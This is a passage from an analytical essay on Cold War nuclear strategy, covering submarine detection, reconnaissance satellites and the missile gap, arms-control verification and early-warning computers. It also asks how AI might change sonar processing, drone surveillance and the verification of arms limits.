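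A ban on MIRVs was also possible for a short period, since both sides could observe the flight tests. By June 1969 the United States had made seven such tests of Minuteman and planned 21 more over the following year, so the opportunity lasted months. There may be no comparable period for AI, because developers can test a recognition program on stored images inside an ordinary building, and much of the underlying technology comes from companies with civilian customers. Field exercises with real launchers and aircraft would be more visible, but an observer could not easily tell whether software or people had done the searching.

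Negotiators might borrow SALT II's solution and count what they can see. They could limit reconnaissance drones or missiles based close to a rival's launchers, and assume that each uses the best available software. Verifying this rule would not require access to the software. But each side would then have a strong reason to improve what the treaty did not count, in this case the AI. The Scowcroft commission identified the same risk in limits on launchers.

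## Did missile submarines stay hidden, and could AI find them?

Submarines were the main American answer to vulnerable silos. American missile submarines appear to have stayed hidden throughout the Cold War, but many Soviet ones did not. They were noisier, they had to pass through waters that the United States and its allies watched, and for years some sailed on a predictable schedule. AI can help a navy pick faint sounds out of background noise, but the most detailed recent studies expect only gradual gains in detection. A new kind of sensor, perhaps one that AI helps to invent, would be a more serious threat to submarines.

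### How navies look for submarines

Radar doesn't penetrate seawater, and light fades within a few hundred meters. Low-frequency sound can travel hundreds of kilometers, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't alert the submarine, but it gives only the direction of the sound, so the listener has to maneuver and take several bearings to estimate the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for its echo. It can find a silent submarine, but the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo.

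In the 1950s the US Navy began laying long lines of hydrophones on the seabed, connected by cable to stations on shore. This Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS) could detect a noisy submarine from far across an ocean. Bearings from two or more lines gave a rough position, and aircraft or submarines then searched the area. *See-through seas* describes a later American network, in use since the 1980s, whose hydrophones sit at a depth that little outside noise reaches, so a submarine passing overhead stands out.

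A navy can avoid having to search for a missile submarine by trailing it from port. An attack submarine, which hunts ships and other submarines, waits outside the enemy port and follows the missile submarine as it leaves.

Searching the open ocean is much harder. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why with a standard model. Suppose a searcher could sweep an SSBN's whole patrol area in ten days and always detects a submarine within range. It would be certain to find a stationary one. A moving submarine, however, may slip into water that the searcher has already covered. If it moves at random, the chance of having found it after *t* days is:

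P = 1 − e^(−t/10)

This gives 63% after ten days, 95% after about 30 and 99% after about 46.

False alarms slow the search further. Detection software may test the incoming sound a million times an hour. If it mistakes noise for a submarine in one test out of a million, it raises 24 false alarms a day. Making the software less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more submarines. A detection also quickly becomes less useful, because six hours later a submarine moving at five knots could be anywhere within an area of about 9,700 square kilometers.

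### What the Navy promised for Polaris

Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile, went on patrol in a nuclear-powered submarine that could stay submerged for weeks. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who headed the Navy from 1955 to 1961, was its main champion. *How Much is Enough?* (Burr, 2009) collects the declassified papers in which Burke and his colleagues explained what they expected from Polaris.

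In December 1957 a Navy planning group under Rear Admiral Roy Johnson argued that deterrence required only the "assured delivery of rather few weapons". Ten weapons that reached their targets would cause a quarter as many casualties as a hundred would. If those weapons were on invulnerable submarines, neither side would gain by striking first, and the Soviet Union would in time build a similar force. Burke added in 1958 that submarines would give leaders "time to think in periods of tension" and would discourage an arms race. Gerard Smith, who later led the American delegation to SALT, argued inside the State Department in 1959 that with an invulnerable force the United States would not have to react instantly to an ambiguous warning.

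Burke wanted 45 submarines carrying 720 missiles, with about 400 of the missiles on station at any time. *How Much is Enough? Part II* (Blanton and Burr, 2010) includes an Air Force record of his testimony to a Senate committee in July 1961, just before he retired. When Senator Stuart Symington questioned whether Polaris was undetectable, Burke replied that it "could not be detected" and that no research in progress showed any promise of changing this.

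The Air Force doubted that the Navy's Polaris submarines could stay on alert and exchange messages while submerged. The Army called the system unproved, and both services questioned its accuracy. Both were competing with the Navy for money, but Albert Wohlstetter of RAND also worried about communications. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. He thought Polaris did well at surviving an attack but would have "severe problems" receiving the order to retaliate, because an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the communication centers.

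### How the Polaris forecasts fared

Burke's claim about detection was too strong even when he made it. SOSUS tracked the first Polaris submarine, USS *George Washington*, from the western Atlantic to Britain in 1961, according to a chronology kept by IUSSCAA, an association of SOSUS veterans. But SOSUS was American, and the Soviet Union had no comparable network in the open Atlantic. No public evidence shows that the Soviets ever tracked American SSBNs for long periods, though the public record is incomplete because neither navy had much reason to publicize a Soviet success.

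The Navy also kept making its missile submarines harder to find. Holmboe (1992) quotes a 1968 memo in which John Foster, the Pentagon research director who later defended MIRVs, proposed a permanent program to keep American SSBNs survivable as Soviet submarines improved. Later American submarines were quieter, and their longer-range missiles let them patrol much more of the ocean, as Burke had predicted in 1959.

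The critics were right about communications for at least a decade. According to The National Interest's *Revealed*, a scientific committee of the Defense Intelligence Agency found dangerous gaps in 1968 in the network that would carry orders to the submarines, and called its transmitters "quite soft". The Navy's solutions included very low radio frequencies, which penetrate some way into the sea, and antennas that submarines could float on the surface. A strategic submarine on alert was in constant contact with the national command, according to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1988). That was a defender's account, but the Navy had clearly made progress.

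Polaris did not hold down the size of the American arsenal. In late 1961 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara rejected Burke's proposal for a small retaliatory force, and he later settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles as a compromise with the Air Force. The first unified American war plan aimed more than 3,200 weapons at over a thousand targets. The Navy got 41 Polaris submarines, nearly as many as Burke wanted, but they supplemented the bombers and ICBMs. Burke may have been right that a smaller force would have been enough to deter Moscow, but he was wrong to expect that showing this would persuade a government that also wanted to be able to attack Soviet forces.

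Even with submarines, leaders were under pressure to act quickly. Submarines let a US president wait, but the country could still lose its bombers and silos in the first half hour of an attack. Once submarine missiles such as the Trident II were accurate enough to destroy silos, they also added to the pressure on Soviet leaders.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

Soviet missile submarines were much easier to track. The Yankee class, which began patrolling off the American coasts in the late 1960s, left port on a strict schedule. IUSSCAA's *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* quotes a history that gives this as one reason American forces tracked the class so effectively in the 1970s. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who later said of the Soviet SSBNs that his command could "do a body count and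 know exactly where they were".

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) used this and other evidence to argue that American intelligence on submarines and mobile missiles was far better than most experts believed. If so, second-strike forces are harder to protect than deterrence theory usually assumes. *Article Review 41* (Ross, 2015) praised the research but predicted that critics would object to its frequent use of words such as "likely" and "could have" to describe American capabilities.

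The evidence for successful tracking is strong, but it doesn't show that the United States could have destroyed the whole Soviet submarine force at once. Jeremiah was speaking from memory about his own command, and some Soviet SSBNs reached the open ocean undetected. From the 1970s, newer Soviet submarines carried missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. Still, Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, judges that American undersea dominance eroded only modestly, beginning at the very end of the Cold War.

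### The Maritime Strategy and Posen's warning

The protected areas near the Soviet coast became known as bastions. In 1986 the US Navy published its Maritime Strategy, which said that American attack submarines would enter the bastions and attack SSBNs during a conventional war. The Navy hoped that Soviet ships would be tied down defending the SSBNs, and that sinking some of the SSBNs would give Moscow a reason to end the war. It had 96 attack submarines in 1985, almost twice as many as in 2022.

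The U.S. policy of targeting Soviet missile submarines was older than it seemed. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that any reasonable analyst would have inferred from official statements since 1970 that these submarines were targets.

Barry Posen warned in 1982 that such operations could cause inadvertent escalation. In a conventional war, NATO would have had good reasons to strike Soviet attack submarines, northern air bases and the radars that protected them. But these strikes would also have exposed the SSBNs, and some American commanders might have sunk an SSBN by mistake because they could not identify it by its sound. As Soviet leaders lost part of their deterrent day by day, they might have concluded that the United States was preparing a first strike.

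Posen was right that a conventional naval campaign would threaten Soviet SSBNs, since the U.S. Navy soon said publicly that it would attack them deliberately. Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have responded with nuclear weapons. Its leaders may have expected such losses and planned for them, but they could still have reacted badly to an attack.

The same problem now arises off China, whose attack submarines and SSBNs share the same waters. Stefanick cites political scientist David Logan's recommendation that Washington consider limiting operations against Chinese SSBNs, even if this made its conventional operations somewhat less effective. AI that reliably distinguished SSBNs from attack submarines could help commanders avoid the SSBNs. But drones that followed SSBNs around a bastion might alarm Beijing well before any fighting began.

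### Predictions of transparent oceans

Analysts have long warned that the oceans would become "transparent", meaning that sensors could find submarines about as readily as radar finds aircraft. The National Interest's *Are U.S. Navy Ballistic Missile Submarines In Big Trouble?* (2019) describes a Cold War calculation by Roger Speed, a Navy consultant, that Soviet ships towing hydrophones across the oceans could locate American ballistic missile submarines. No public evidence suggests that the Soviet navy managed to do so.

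In January 2015, Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* reported on a study by Bryan Clark, a former submariner. It said that the oceans were already becoming more transparent, and that low-frequency sonar, flashing LEDs and more computing power were making submarines "much easier to detect". This claim is hard to judge because it could be true of a diesel submarine near the coast and false of an SSBN in mid-ocean. The evidence so far counts against it for SSBNs. Almost twelve years later, no navy has publicly demonstrated a way to track them across an ocean, and Stefanick writes that passive sonar ranges appear to be shrinking. In 2009 a British and a French SSBN collided in the Atlantic, which is some evidence of how quiet these submarines had become.

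It is too early to test two other forecasts. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 study from the Australian National University, judged it at least likely that the oceans would become transparent by the 2050s in most circumstances. A 2025 article in the UK Defence Journal suggested that this might happen by the 2030s. Stefanick, by contrast, expects SSBNs to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

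Announcements of new sensors are weak evidence for either view. In September 2025 The Guardian described a steady stream of reported breakthroughs, many of them speculative and most from China, in quantum sensing, satellite tracking and other methods. A sensor that detects a metal object in a test tank or a calm bay may not work from a useful distance or in bad weather, and it may give its operators too many false alarms.

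*Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) modeled how ocean warming affects underwater sound and found that submarine detection ranges were shrinking in most of the areas it studied.

### Why an attacker must find every submarine

If an attacker found most of an enemy's SSBNs, the remaining ones could still retaliate. A single American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads. Blanton and Burr point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the US Air Force could not guarantee that an air strike would destroy every Soviet missile on the island. The chance that even one would survive helped deter the United States from attacking.

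If an attacker has a probability *p* of locating each submarine at the moment of attack, and the searches are independent, the probability of locating all *n* of them is pⁿ:

| Chance of finding each submarine | One at sea | Five at sea | Ten at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An attacker with a 90% chance of finding each submarine would still miss at least one of five about 40% of the time. Britain and France are less protected, because each usually has only one or two SSBNs on patrol.

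The calculation assumes that finding one submarine doesn't change the chance of finding the others. That is reasonable if success depends on local weather or a captain's choice of route, but not if one discovery would expose the whole force. Suppose a new satellite sensor has a 50% chance of working, and would reveal every submarine if it worked and none if it didn't. Each submarine still has a 50% chance of being found, but the chance of losing all five rises from 3% to 50%. The attacker could also test the sensor on its own submarines first, and strike only if it worked.

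The Yankee patrol schedule was a weakness of this kind, since it affected a whole class of submarines. In 1983 the Scowcroft commission recommended research on smaller submarines, so that each loss would matter less. Having more submarines helps if an attacker finds one by luck, but not if a sensor can detect them all. Mobile missiles and bombers are a better safeguard against such a sensor because an attacker needs different sensors to find them.

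An attacker that located the submarines would also have to destroy them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that expects very rapid progress in AI, still gives low odds to a disarming strike on nuclear forces alone. As with mobile launchers, the attacker might need many warheads for each submarine, and it would have to destroy every target at the same time.

### What AI could add to the search

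The strongest case for using AI to find submarines is in processing sound. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary.

If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so software that could recognize a signal half as strong would detect a submarine about 41% farther away. Where layers of water keep the sound from spreading up or down, the range could double. These gains are useful, but quieter submarines and noisier seas could cancel them. Stefanick adds that no algorithm can make up for a signal that is too weak, and that too many false alarms can make tracking software fail even with unlimited computing power.

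Drones could bring sensors closer to submarines. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* envisions thousands of uncrewed craft that map the seabed and follow submarines. But if each drone moved at five kilometers an hour and could detect an SSBN five kilometers away, it would sweep 1,200 square kilometers a day, and a navy would need 25,000 drones to sweep 30 million square kilometers of ocean daily. If each drone raised one false alarm every ten days, the fleet would produce 2,500 a day.

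Covering a bastion of one million square kilometers would take only about 830 drones. But the defender could hunt the drones there with its own ships, aircraft and sensors. Underwater drones also lack the endurance to follow a nuclear-powered submarine for weeks. They must send messages to combine their acoustic data, and those messages can reveal their positions.

Stefanick argues that the same technologies will help the defender more, at least in waters near home. For example, an attack submarine might take 30 days on average to find an SSBN in a bastion, while the defender's seabed sensors take ten days on average to find the attack submarine. If both searches are random, the sensors find the attack submarine first 75% of the time. Doubling the number of sensors raises this to about 86%. An SSBN crew that suspects it is being followed can also lead the pursuer past the sensors, a maneuver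 Cold War analysts called "delousing".

This makes it unlikely that AI will reproduce the American success against Soviet submarines. That success depended largely on the submarines being noisy, and submarines are getting quieter. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that even China's SSBNs were not loud enough for the United States to be highly certain of finding them in a crisis. China is also investing heavily in its underwater forces. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) described China's program as arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War.

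The possibility that AI will speed up research is harder to dismiss. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, the field would have made about a century's worth of progress at the old pace. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but it points to a weakness in the more reassuring studies, whose estimates of 20 years or "coming decades" depend on how fast research moves.

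Some physical limits would remain. A submarine's magnetic field weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so a magnetic sensor would have to be about a thousand times as sensitive to detect it ten times as far away, and natural magnetic variations might still hide the signal. Satellites with radar can sometimes detect the surface disturbance a submarine makes, but Stefanick found no evidence that they can reliably track a ballistic missile submarine moving slowly at great depth. New sensors would also need trials at sea, which would take time even if AI designed the sensors quickly.

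Faster research would also help the defender, if the defender knew what to defend against. A navy can respond to a drone fleet or a new seabed array because it can see them being built, but it might not learn that a rival had found a new way to use data from satellites already in orbit. Such a discovery could expose every submarine at once, and the navy could go on trusting its SSBNs after they had stopped being safe.

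## Did reconnaissance satellites calm the arms race?

Supporters of reconnaissance satellites hoped they would make war less likely by letting each side see the other's forces. In 1961 American satellites helped end the false belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. But both countries still built more than a thousand ICBMs each, and the American announcement that Moscow was behind probably helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. Satellites did more to calm the rivalry after 1972, when each government used them to check that the other was keeping to agreed limits on missile launchers. Throughout, military planners also used the photographs to locate targets.

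### What the first satellites could see

Once a Corona satellite had used up its film, it dropped the film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught as it parachuted down. According to *CORONA*, a history from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, twelve missions failed before a test capsule came back safely. The first mission to return pictures launched on August 18, 1960. It photographed 1.65 million square miles, about a fifth of the Soviet Union, and brought back more film than the U-2 spy plane had in four years.

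That satellite spent only a day in orbit, and according to the U.S. Army's *Project Corona* its camera could resolve nothing smaller than 35 to 40 feet. It could show a new rail spur or a large clearing in a forest, but not a truck. By the end of the program the best cameras could resolve objects of five to seven feet. Corona flew 145 missions by May 1972, or about one a month, and clouds often hid the ground.

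Pictures this infrequent were still enough to count fixed launch sites, because the sites took so long to build. Suppose a satellite passes over once a month and clouds hide the site half the time. If construction takes 18 months, the chance that clouds block every pass is less than one in 200,000. Monthly pictures are useless, however, for following a missile on a truck.

### Open Skies and spying from space

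President Eisenhower had hoped to get such pictures by agreement. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, he proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. He argued that this "Open Skies" plan would reduce the danger of a surprise attack and so relax tensions. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, dismissed it as a scheme for espionage. He also had a practical reason to refuse, because secrecy hid where Soviet bases were and how little was on some of them.

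Moscow made the same charge against satellites. In 1962 it asked the United Nations to declare that collecting intelligence from orbit was incompatible with the peaceful purposes of space exploration. American officials also feared that the Soviet Union would shoot satellites down, as it had shot down a U-2 in May 1960. Both countries developed weapons to destroy satellites. The United States based nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles in the Pacific in the 1960s, and in 1968 the Soviet Union began test interceptions of its own target satellites. But neither country is known to have destroyed one of the other's satellites.

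The Soviet objection was awkward from the start, because Sputnik had crossed other countries without permission in 1957. It became more awkward in 1962, when the Soviet Union began flying its own photographic satellites. By the end of 1963 Soviet diplomats had stopped raising it, apparently because their country now had its own satellites to protect.

### The missile gap in numbers

The "missile gap" was the belief, widespread in Washington from 1957, that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. There was little evidence for it. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of declassified papers and histories, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of one early estimate. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence had predicted that the Soviets would have 500 long-range bombers and, when that forecast failed, applied the same number to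 missiles.

The last official estimate before the first Corona pictures was issued on August 1, 1960. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* states that analysts could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the known test range, so they relied partly on what they thought Soviet planners would want. The Army and Navy expected 200 launchers by mid-1963, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. For mid-1961, the Army and Navy had expected 50, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

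The table shows how the estimates fell. The actual numbers come from later analysis in the collection edited by Bird and Bird.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, CIA or majority | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, CIA or majority | Mid-1963, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
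| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

Satellites were only partly responsible for this. The August 1960 film contained no direct evidence about ICBM deployment, and the first pictures of an ICBM site, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, came from a mission launched that December. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Meanwhile, activity at the test range showed that Soviet engineers were working on smaller missiles, which suggested that Moscow had decided not to build many of its first, very cumbersome ICBM. Photographs from June and July 1961 then showed two more launch complexes.

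It was harder to show that large numbers of other missiles did not exist. By September, American intelligence had good coverage of just over half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. It had found five confirmed or possible complexes, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which reproduces the September estimate. Analysts assumed that a new complex would have eight launchers, so a force of 200 would need 25 complexes, and pictures of half the area should have shown about twelve. If the complexes were scattered at random, the chance of finding five or fewer would be about one in 500.

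The same reasoning could not rule out the Air Force's new figure of 50 launchers, which would have required only six or seven complexes. Satellites made the largest estimates untenable but still allowed a smaller disagreement. The September forecast for mid-1963 still proved right. Another estimate published by the State Department shows that by October 1963 analysts had identified 18 complexes and judged 105 to 120 launchers operational.

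### What Washington did with the good news

The United States built 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs after 1961, though it should have bought fewer missiles if satellites had calmed the arms race. At the JFK Library's panel *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said President Kennedy asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara why the country needed so many. The answer was largely political, since nobody wanted to be blamed if the Soviet Union began a large program and the United States fell behind a few years later.

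Satellites may have helped stop the growth of the American ICBM force, which leveled off at 1,054 missiles in 1967 although the Soviet force was still expanding. That year President Johnson told an audience in Nashville that space photography had shown the government's old guesses to be far off, and that the United States had been building things it did not need. But the country soon began to deploy missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs), so the limit on launchers was only a partial restraint.

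Reconnaissance satellites made the Soviet missile buildup visible but did not prevent it. A US intelligence paper reposted by The Black Vault estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972, including 120 that might have been meant for targets in Europe.

### The October 1961 speech and Cuba

On October 21, 1961, a month after the revised estimate, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. In the excerpts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said that the country had 600 heavy bombers and many other weapons. He also said that the United States could deliver at least as much after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first.

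Moscow was then pressuring West Berlin. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric said the speech was aimed partly at the dispute over access to the city and partly at concerns within NATO. In another interview, held by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, he said the administration also wanted to show Khrushchev that it did not feel weak after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

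Naftali argues that the speech backfired. Khrushchev had been bluffing because he feared that the United States would exploit Soviet weakness. Once he knew that the Americans had seen through the bluff, he told the Soviet leadership that the United States would start using its strength to win concessions, as he had tried to do. In Naftali's view, Khrushchev responded by applying pressure around the world in 1962, and the Cuban missile crisis followed.

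The CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) gives this some support. It cites a reliable Soviet source who said that by mid-January 1962 Khrushchev had decided to do his best to correct the imbalance by the end of the year. He could not build ICBMs at home that fast, but he had plenty of shorter-range missiles, and 40 launchers in Cuba would increase the number of Soviet missiles that could reach the United States by more than half. The CIA considered the change in the balance of power by far the most important attraction, but it also listed Berlin, competition with China and the defense of Cuba. It warned that two or more opinions were possible on almost every question about Soviet motives.

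The speech may have mattered less than the intelligence behind it. Khrushchev already knew that he was weak, and Moscow would have learned that Washington knew this too, even without Gilpatric. The columnist Joseph Alsop had published the main finding of the September estimate four days after its completion, and John Prados, another historian on the panel, pointed out that a Soviet spy at the Pentagon had access to such estimates. But Washington chose to announce the finding publicly during a crisis, even though Kennedy had a private channel to Khrushchev. Naftali found no sign that anyone in the administration suggested using that channel.

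Reconnaissance also uncovered the missiles in Cuba. U-2 photographs taken on October 14, 1962 gave Kennedy several days to think before the Soviet government knew he had found the missiles. The pictures started the crisis, but Kennedy would probably have had fewer choices if he had learned of the missiles only once they were all operational.

### National technical means

Satellites became part of arms control on May 26, 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty limiting missile defenses and the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles. Each side would check the other's compliance with its own "national technical means", which included satellites, though the word "satellite" appears in neither text. Both promised not to interfere with the other's means of checking or deliberately conceal weapons in ways that would impede it. The United States did not officially acknowledge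 having photographic satellites until 1978.

SALT I set limits on weapons and facilities that satellites could count well, such as silos, large radars, and submarines in shipyards. Satellite images could not show missiles in storage or how many warheads each missile carried. Mobile ICBMs were also hard to count, and the American delegation declared that it would regard any deployment of them during the agreement as inconsistent with the agreement's purpose.

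The NRO maintains that satellites and intercepted signals gave American officials consistently accurate counts of Soviet missiles, bombers and submarines for the rest of the Cold War. That is a fair claim about the number of launchers, but it doesn't extend to the quality of the missiles, whose accuracy American estimates overstated in the 1970s.

New START contained similar bans on interference and concealment, which lapsed with the treaty in February 2026. The United States and Russia still fly satellites over each other's missile fields, but the treaty no longer requires either country to leave its silos uncovered.

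### Photographs as target lists

Satellite photographs that let analysts count missile sites also let planners target them. The September 1961 estimate, for example, not only lowered the ICBM figure but also reported about 50 sites in the western Soviet Union with some 200 launch pads for medium-range missiles. Analysts had thought that mobile units operated these missiles, but the photographs showed that most or all of them used fixed sites with no protection against a nearby nuclear explosion. This confirmed a serious threat to NATO governments within range, and it also gave American targeting staff the locations of missiles that could previously have been anywhere.

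The low ICBM count had a similar double effect, relieving Americans' fear of a Soviet first strike but also making an American one easier to imagine. In early September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen of the White House staff sent General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, a sketch of a small surprise attack on Soviet long-range forces, which looked feasible because there were so few targets. In the same week, Cabell (1961) told Taylor in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61* that the CIA's existing figure of 50 to 100 Soviet ICBM launchers was probably too high. The attack never went beyond a study.

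Soviet leaders were therefore right that Open Skies and satellites would help their enemy choose targets. Eisenhower was also right that pictures could remove unfounded fears, although in 1961 they did so for only one side.

### When information calms

The cases suggest that better information makes rivals less afraid when both sides have it, when their forces could survive an attack even after being located, and when the information shows a smaller threat than they had feared.

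| Case | Did both sides have it? | Could forces survive being seen? | Was the news good? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, 1961 | No | Few Soviet missiles could | Only for Washington | American relief, Soviet alarm |
| SALT I, 1972 | Yes, unequally | Yes, in silos and submarines | Mostly: rough equality | Limits on launchers |
| Window of vulnerability, late 1970s | Yes, unequally | American silos seemed doubtful | No | New American missiles |

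Long points out that the 1972 agreements lasted even though the Soviet Union was far behind in both warning and intelligence satellites by 1980. This weakens the common view that the two sides need equally good intelligence. Soviet satellites may only have needed to be good enough to count silos. Moscow could also read American budgets and newspapers, so it depended less on satellite pictures than Washington did.

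The survivability of each side's missiles seems to have mattered more than the satellites themselves. In 1961 most Soviet long-range missiles were too exposed to survive an attack once the United States had found them, and Khrushchev looked for a quick remedy. By 1972 each country could let the other photograph its silos because many were hardened against attack and it also had missile submarines. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of survivability from that of politics. Satellite photographs made limits on launchers possible to check, and both governments also wanted an agreement in 1972 for reasons unrelated to satellites.

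### AI as an aid to verification

In 1961 analysts recognized Soviet launch complexes partly because the complexes resembled structures that the U-2 had photographed at the test range. Image-recognition software similarly learns from labeled examples, and it can search far more pictures than people can. That would help show that something does not exist, which requires examining nearly every place it might be. The software would not help much in recognizing a site unlike any in its examples.

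Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, study a related contest, between states that want to build nuclear weapons secretly and those trying to catch them. They see promise in automated analysis of satellite images, including thermal images that can reveal a working reactor. But detection without human help remains difficult because states disguise their facilities. The organization that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

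Allison and Herzog's model subtracts an index of the ability to evade detection from an index of the ability to detect. They set detection at 50 and evasion at 20, so detection starts with an advantage of 30. Commercial AI then improves evasion smoothly, while detection improves in jumps, often after a crisis, as it did with Corona. If evasion doubled every two years and detection stood still, the advantage would disappear in less than three years. The starting numbers are assumptions, and the model does not cover the surveillance of existing arsenals. Its most useful point for arms control is that a good detection program is little use if an inspectorate spends years getting permission to run it.

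Public satellite images can also help people judge whether a nuclear threat is serious. Withorne, in *Using emerging technology for escalation management*, counted Russian ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) at Gadzhiyevo, the Northern Fleet's submarine base. On February 23, 2022, the day before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five of seven operational submarines were in port. Three days later, radar images suggested that only two were. In October 2022, amid Russian nuclear threats and an exercise, one or two were in port. During another round of threats in March 2023, the number was three or four, which is normal. Withorne concludes that this normal count helped to discredit the threats.

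Software could make such counts every day and establish what is normal far better than a handful of pictures can. But the counts are more reliable than any conclusion about intentions drawn from them. A government may send submarines to sea because it means to attack, because it fears an attack, or because it knows that people are counting. If outside observers treat an empty pier as proof that a threat is real, a government has an easy way to make its threats more convincing.

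### Continuous surveillance and faked data

The Gadzhiyevo counts show that verification and targeting still use the same pictures. If an image reassures the public because most submarines are in port, an attacker can also see from it that most of them are in one place. Commercial satellites now provide detailed images daily. If AI combined these with radar and intercepted signals quickly enough to follow mobile launchers as they moved, it would provide tracking that Corona could not. The launchers' owner would then no longer meet the survival condition, even if the attacker still had to find a way to hit them in time.

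One way to separate the two uses is by how quickly each needs images. A week-old picture is good enough to check how many launchers a country owns, but nearly useless for striking one that moves every day. Rivals could agree to display mobile launchers at their garrisons at set times, let AI count them, and keep them hidden in between. This would reveal the size of a force without revealing where it is between displays. Either side could still watch continuously with its own satellites, so the agreement would make verification less dangerous but would not make the launchers any safer.

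Faked data could undo the benefits of openness more cheaply than an anti-satellite weapon could. A state might feed false signals to a rival's sensors or release a generated image of missiles leaving their base. Governments with their own satellites could check a suspicious image, though perhaps not before it had influenced a crisis. Journalists and independent analysts would often depend on a few companies for real images to check it against.

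The bomber scare of the 1950s is an early example of the problem. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American officers counted 28 new long-range bombers, and the Air Force assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many. Naftali says the same aircraft flew past repeatedly, but nobody has confirmed this, according to a note to Kaplan's account in Bird and Bird's collection. Either way, the count contributed to a forecast of 500 bombers that never appeared.

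CIA economists exposed the error by examining the bombers' tail numbers. In photographs taken near the factory, the numbers ended in 10 to 14 or 20 to 24, but never in 15 to 19. The factory was evidently building the bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. An AI system that only counted aircraft in the sky more accurately would have repeated the officers' mistake. To catch such a deception, it would need records the deceiver had not thought to falsify, and people would have to believe those records over the more alarming pictures.

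## Did early computers raise the risk of accidental war?

Early-warning computers created new ways for a government to wrongly believe it was under attack. Several false alarms reached senior officers, and during two of them in June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines. No public record shows that an American or Soviet leader considered a launch because of a false alarm. Officers usually found the error within minutes by checking sensors that the fault had not affected. AI could speed up these checks, but it could also weaken them if one program handles the data from every sensor.

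### What the computers did

SAGE, the American network that tracked approaching bombers, also helped controllers direct fighters toward them. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, dates SAGE's completion to December 1961, when missiles were already replacing bombers as the main threat.

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) opened its first site at Thule, Greenland, in 1960. Each search radar swept two fans of radio waves across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, giving the computer two positions and the time between them. Since a missile coasts after its engines stop, the computer could use these to estimate its path and roughly where it would land. The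 system would provide at least 15 minutes of warning. In the 1970s, satellites that detected the heat of missile engines raised this to perhaps 27 minutes.

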